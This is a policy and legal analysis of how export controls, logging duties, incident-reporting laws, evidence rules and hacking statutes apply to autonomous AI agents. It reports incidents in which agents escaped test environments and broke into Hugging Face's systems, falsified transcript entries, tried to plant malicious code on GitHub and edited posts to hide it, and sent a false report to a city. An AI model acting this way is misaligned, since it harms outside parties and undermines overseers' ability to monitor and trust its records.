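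The threshold is easier to avoid when running thousands of separate agents than when training one large model. Training across several sites would require connecting them so closely that they would probably count as "linked", while agents can work independently.

Companies sometimes restructure so that their parent is no longer in China. To discourage this, the bureau wants data centres to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country, which is a wider test than the one for the licence itself. These checks should reveal a Chinese investor's minority stake in the Singapore company, even if the investor is not its parent, which would give the seller a reason to ask more questions.

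### The government's case

The government's main argument is that the rules should treat renting chips and shipping them consistently. A supplier already needs a licence to ship these chips to a Chinese company, and renting that company the same chips in a Malaysian data centre gives it much the same computing power. In the rule's text, the government lists the harms it fears if restricted companies get such access, including better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

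There is decent evidence that companies were using the gap. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that imports of advanced chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply as the US tightened its controls on China, and attributes the rise largely to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. Some of the chips may have been smuggled into China instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

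The US also permits some direct sales to China under licence, which makes its policy harder to follow. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, one licence condition is that the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Another caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. Allowing these sales makes it hard for the government to argue that no Chinese company should have the chips, though it can still argue that it wants to decide on both purchases and rentals.

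### Does the bureau have authority over a service?

For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it did not regulate rented computing. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not export anything, because it does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

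On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when the bureau issued its rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had lobbied for the bill. A company that challenged the rule in court would surely cite that lobbying as evidence that the bureau lacked the power to issue the rule without a new law.

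At least for new shipments, the bureau can point out that it has long regulated exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods, and that the rule formally requires a licence for the chips, not for the rental. The argument that a change of use counts as a transfer is weaker, because the chips stay in the same building with the same operator.

The bureau's position looks weakest for existing facilities, because a data centre can continue to serve a Chinese customer without anyone shipping a chip or changing how its chips are used. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The stated penalty for operating without the licence is "future export restrictions", so the bureau seems to be relying on these data centres' need to buy more chips.

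The bureau also claims that part of this was already illegal. It reads a 2023 rule as having required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a restricted company was going to use more than half of the centre's computing power. The bureau tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". Companies that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to object.

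The rule may not have had the whole government's support either. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

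### What data centres can check

A data centre can ask a customer for registration papers, a list of owners and details of who pays the bill. It can check these against public company registers, though some countries' registers do not show the real owners. It usually has no contract with its customers' customers, so in the example the Norwegian operator would have to ask the Irish reseller, which would have to ask the Polish firm who the model was being trained for. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to rewrite contracts so that they can demand such answers. False answers would still be hard to detect, because compute providers do not normally look at what their customers run.

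Under one exemption in the rule, no licence is necessary if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and it may not generate new content. A social media company could easily run a recommender and a chatbot on the same kind of chip. Measuring power use would not help much to tell them apart, because both need training and inference, so the data centre would mostly have to rely on the customer's account of what it is running.

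Apart from this exemption, the rule concerns the customer's identity. It should produce a record of the ultimate owner behind a large foreign rental, which investigators have often lacked. If a fleet of agents ran on such a rental, investigators could in principle trace its network address to the data centre and then to a parent company. They would still need legal power to obtain the records, and the records would not show which model or run had acted.

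These checks will not apply to most individual agents. In the restaurant case, none of the companies had a restricted owner, and the three hundred agents needed far fewer than 758 H100s.

### Costs to other countries

Data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but they must investigate their customers to American standards or risk losing their supply. Foreign products with a small share of American components are often exempt from US export rules, but the bureau has ruled out that exemption for servers that contain these chips and are intended for a restricted use.

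Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for any use, because the American government considers the risk of smuggling through these countries unusually high. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than its Malaysian competitors, so the Malaysian government probably won't see the exemption as a security measure.

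The rule also affects countries with no obvious connection to rented computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli chip designers will have immediate difficulties unless the bureau has already approved them, because the rule requires chip factories to check designers more strictly. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions or tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

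The rule gives the US influence over foreign data centres only while they want American technology. If the checks are too burdensome, some operators may look for non-American chips, and the bureau would learn less about their customers than it does now.

### Checking where chips are

Customer checks at a data centre do not cover chips that never arrived there. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification and to report any that are diverted.

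One possible method is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Network delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. The operator could cheat only by extracting the key and using it to answer from another machine.

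Such a check could reveal that chips sold to the Norwegian data centre had gone to China. It would not detect the arrangement with the Irish reseller, because every chip was in Norway, where it was supposed to be.

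## Legal duties to keep logs, report incidents and produce evidence

Export checks may show who rented a group of chips, but they don't record what an agent did on those chips. Other laws require companies to keep logs, report incidents or give evidence to a court. Lawmakers mostly wrote these rules for AI products that companies sell, so the rules are poorly suited to cases where an agent escapes from a developer's own tests.

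### Keeping logs under the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps to select job applicants or control borders. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article sets three purposes for the logs, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the business using it monitor its operation, but the article does not list tracing a harmful action to the person responsible as a purpose.

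The EU AI Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the "provider", and the business that uses it the "deployer". In the restaurant case, these would be the software firm and the lettings company. The Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

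Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the false tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic found after 72 days. It might not have been long enough for Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident, which went undiscovered for between six and eight months.

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a log could satisfy it and still do badly on a more concrete test that the law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests in an article republished by Mondaq. In this test, a company picks one important agent workflow and tries to establish, from records alone, what instructions the agent received, which model and credentials it used, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval. The company also checks which records somebody could edit and which would still exist after 90 days.

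None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

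Even then, they would probably not cover the agent in the restaurant case, because answering tenants' complaints is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The software firm could legally keep no copy of the report it sent to the city.

Internal research models mostly fall outside the Act too. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system or model on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of the system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when an agent leaves its test environment by accident. A developer could reasonably reply that it had planned no real-world trial, and a regulator would have trouble arguing that the escape turned an internal test into one.

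### Reporting an incident

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the EU have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's more closely.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
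| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little or no effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

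Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to for now. It was not postponed, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

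The July intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so only the fourth form could fit. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Some agents falsified entries in their transcripts, and a prosecutor could argue that this was deception aimed at monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the falsifications Wijk and colleagues saw were small, obvious tests that hardly demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

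If the intrusion qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the deadline for reporting it was 4 August. The public can't easily check whether the company filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

The deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that leaves its transcripts unread can stay within the law for months. Anthropic could have done so between April and July even if its first incidents had met the definition. None of the four laws in the table requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems the agent entered. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 29 days before it told the Australian government, and a prompt report to an office in California would not have helped Services Australia.

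In the EU, whether OpenAI had to report the July intrusion may depend on the model. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market. Article 55 therefore covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, but probably not the unreleased research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. A report based on GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement would have been due on 25 July.

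The case for high thresholds is that regulators would otherwise receive more reports than they could read. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and most of those cases may have been trivial. But aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and the July intrusion looks like one. Requiring a brief standard notice whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, and a full report only for serious cases, would not burden companies much.

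SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their systems. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In Fortune, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the law's requirements very low because a company essentially chooses its own safety plan and then has to be honest about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

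### Preserving evidence in the United States

A claimant or prosecutor may need records that no reporting law covers. In the United States, people who expect a lawsuit often first tell the other side to preserve evidence. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they directed the company to preserve everything relating "in any way" to the Hugging Face intrusion. Forkast reports that they included unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures in the demand, and warned that a court could penalise the company for losing evidence.

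By then, some of the most useful evidence may have been lost. OpenAI had replaced the server that held the agents' message board 29 days earlier. A court would be unlikely to punish OpenAI for that, since the company was repairing a break-in and the agents had not yet reached Hugging Face. US federal courts generally require proof that a party meant to deprive its opponent of lost electronic records before they impose the harshest penalties.

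State attorneys general then issued OpenAI subpoenas, which compel a company to hand over material. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced one in August, and California served another on 30 September. In its November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

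California and 24 other jurisdictions had already asked Congress in September to go further and give government investigators a broad mandate and direct access to companies' books and records, according to the California Attorney General's page of announcements, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

### The EU's new rules on proof

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will help claimants by making manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

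Suppose a woman buys an agent to tidy her home computer, and it deletes her family photographs. The company's transcript may explain why, but she can't see it. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the instruction she gave and a list of the missing files. The court can then order the company to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. The company can also ask for evidence from her.

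Normally she has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier in several situations:

| What happens | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence after an order | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
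| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| The case is excessively difficult to prove, especially because it is so technical, and she shows that her account is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. For instance, if it withholds the transcript, it could still use other evidence to show that the agent worked properly and that she had told the agent to delete the folder.

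A court can order a company to disclose only evidence that it has at its disposal. If the company never kept a transcript, perhaps because the customer's contract specified zero data retention, it has not failed to disclose one. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for difficult cases and show that a defect was likely. This seems to give companies a reason to record less, but a company without a transcript would also find it hard to rebut the claimant's account, so a careful company might prefer to keep one.

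The directive also helps claimants identify the right company. If a claimant can't identify any responsible business in the EU, she can ask the distributor that sold the product to name one. A distributor that fails to do so within a month can become liable itself. A reseller that sells someone else's agent under its own brand therefore has good reason to know where the agent came from.

Businesses can't claim under the directive, because it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and any data that they use for work, even if they also use it privately. It does not cover the day's income that the restaurant owner lost. Hugging Face could not claim either.

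A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of them. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, and it would have covered businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics thought the proposal duplicated the product liability rules, but the restaurant owner's case shows that it only partly did. The right to disclosure would not have applied in that case, however, because the agent was not high-risk. Claims that depend on fault are now governed by the national law of each member state.

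### Suing the operator without identifying the model

A court can often decide a case without knowing which agent or even which model acted. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is an example. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. The state also claims that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers a considerable number of people and its potential harm outweighs its social value.

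Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) points out that the public doesn't know exactly which models took part. This hardly matters to California's case, because OpenAI admits that the agents were its own and the state is challenging the company's decisions. Evidence about the 27 June alert and why staff let the run continue would be more useful to the state than proof of which of the 700 agents stole a particular password.

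California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalties would total

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements, and reach a much larger figure. But the orders and the profits are probably what matter most. The 80 cases are also OpenAI's own count of times it lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

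Some details of the state's account will need checking against OpenAI's records. The complaint says OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. The August *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from the other attorneys general, gives a similar account. OpenAI's technical report says that its staff began stopping the runs on 19 July after an internal alert, and that they contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials. The difference affects how OpenAI's monitoring should be judged, but it isn't a complete defence, because by OpenAI's own account nobody there connected the agents with the intrusion until Hugging Face replied.

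Pusateri objected that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. That objection may help with public opinion, but it could hurt in court. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expect most civil claims over such incidents to allege negligence, which requires claimants to show that a developer failed to prevent foreseeable harm. Repeated break-ins by agents into other people's systems make it harder for any developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

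Four nonprofit groups took this approach further by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together. They filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) four days before California's complaint, and cited incidents that involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. A court may want a closer connection between each company and a specific harm.

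### Computer-trespass laws and intent

Laws against hacking usually require intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the agents' actions would probably have broken the law if a person had carried them out. But OpenAI's staff had tried, though poorly, to keep the agents off the internet, which suggests that they did not intend the intrusion.

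Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that prosecutors could rely on recklessness. One part of the CFAA applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Running a hacking test with safeguards off and a route to the internet might count as reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor still has to prove that someone intended the access.

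They also cite the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted after his self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. Morris did not direct the program once it was running, and he had not meant to do so much damage. However, he intended it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to break into practice targets, so the precedent is weaker than it first appears.

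A ruling in August 2026 complicated the question of who "accesses" a website. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity not to use its AI products on Amazon's store, and that Perplexity declined to give the assistant a browser name that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an order against Perplexity in March 2026.

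On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled that order. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Even so, the judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win, reasoning that the user had accessed Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person" (quoted by the law firm Shumaker). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law also failed for now.

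That result makes sense for an assistant that buys what its user asks for. The same reasoning could help either side in a dispute over the July intrusion. If an agent is only a tool, its actions are attributed to whoever was using it, and OpenAI was the only user. But OpenAI could reply that the user in Amazon's case had asked to visit Amazon's website, whereas nobody had asked the agents to visit Hugging Face's servers. Shumaker stresses that the court announced no general rule for attributing an agent's actions. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that companies can still face claims under contract and other civil law.

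In June, President Trump signed an order directing the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise companies to record, in advance, who approved each reduction in safeguards and what containment they relied on. Those records would help a company show that it had considered the risk. They would be even more useful to an investigator looking into a company that had not.

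#### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same difficulty, because its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could have faced this difficulty in July 2026, when agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it.

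According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no agent escaped. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to wrongly believe that they could not solve the task within its intended limits. Those choices look careless in hindsight, but they don't show that anybody at AISI intended or knew about an intrusion.

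Contract law is easier to apply because a breach usually doesn't depend on intent. GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of those terms perhaps the most immediate legal basis for a claim.

eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had developed the models behind the agents, both replied that the test conditions did not reflect normal use of their products. AISI accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. The developers did, however, let it switch off their filters, and a court might ask what they had required in return.

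AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub what had happened before publishing its report on 4 August. This disclosure was much faster than most by AI companies in 2026, although none of the reporting laws in the table appears to have required it. After someone challenged one agent, it edited its public posts to look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler argues that this makes independent, unalterable logs more important, because the agent under investigation had written some of the evidence.

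AISI still can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The timing may affect how foreseeable the harm was, but guilt under the hacking laws depends on what a person intended, so even a transcript clearly showing that the agent knew would not be enough by itself to convict anyone.

### Privacy and the 2025 preservation order

Keeping records for investigators means keeping records about many people who have done nothing wrong. In May 2025, while The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API customers. It did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs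 to preserve.

The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI argued that the order to preserve chats overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the dispute. Both had a point, since a court can't examine deleted chats, and very few of the preserved ones could have related to newspaper articles.

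OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts the publishers had flagged, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

A sample of chats suits a copyright case in which publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. It would be nearly useless for tracing one agent, because it would probably leave out the relevant chat.

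The GDPR pushes companies towards shorter retention by allowing them to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Companies may keep records they need for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law, but an American court order does not automatically provide a legal basis for retention. A New York court could therefore order a company to keep a European user's chats that the GDPR requires it to delete. The AI Act avoids a direct conflict by letting data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs.

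People may also object to who reads the records, though logs do little for safety if nobody is allowed to read them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent.

Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by treating an agent's actions differently from a person's conversations. A record that an agent submitted a form to a city at 03:12 reveals much less about people than a tenant's full chatbot history, and the city already has a copy of the form. Companies could keep such records for a year or more and delete the conversations much sooner. If the restaurant owner sued, a judge could order the software firm to preserve transcripts only for those of its three hundred agents that had contacted the city that night. This would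 work only if she sued before the firm deleted those transcripts, which is a good reason to require the city to tell her promptly where the report came from.
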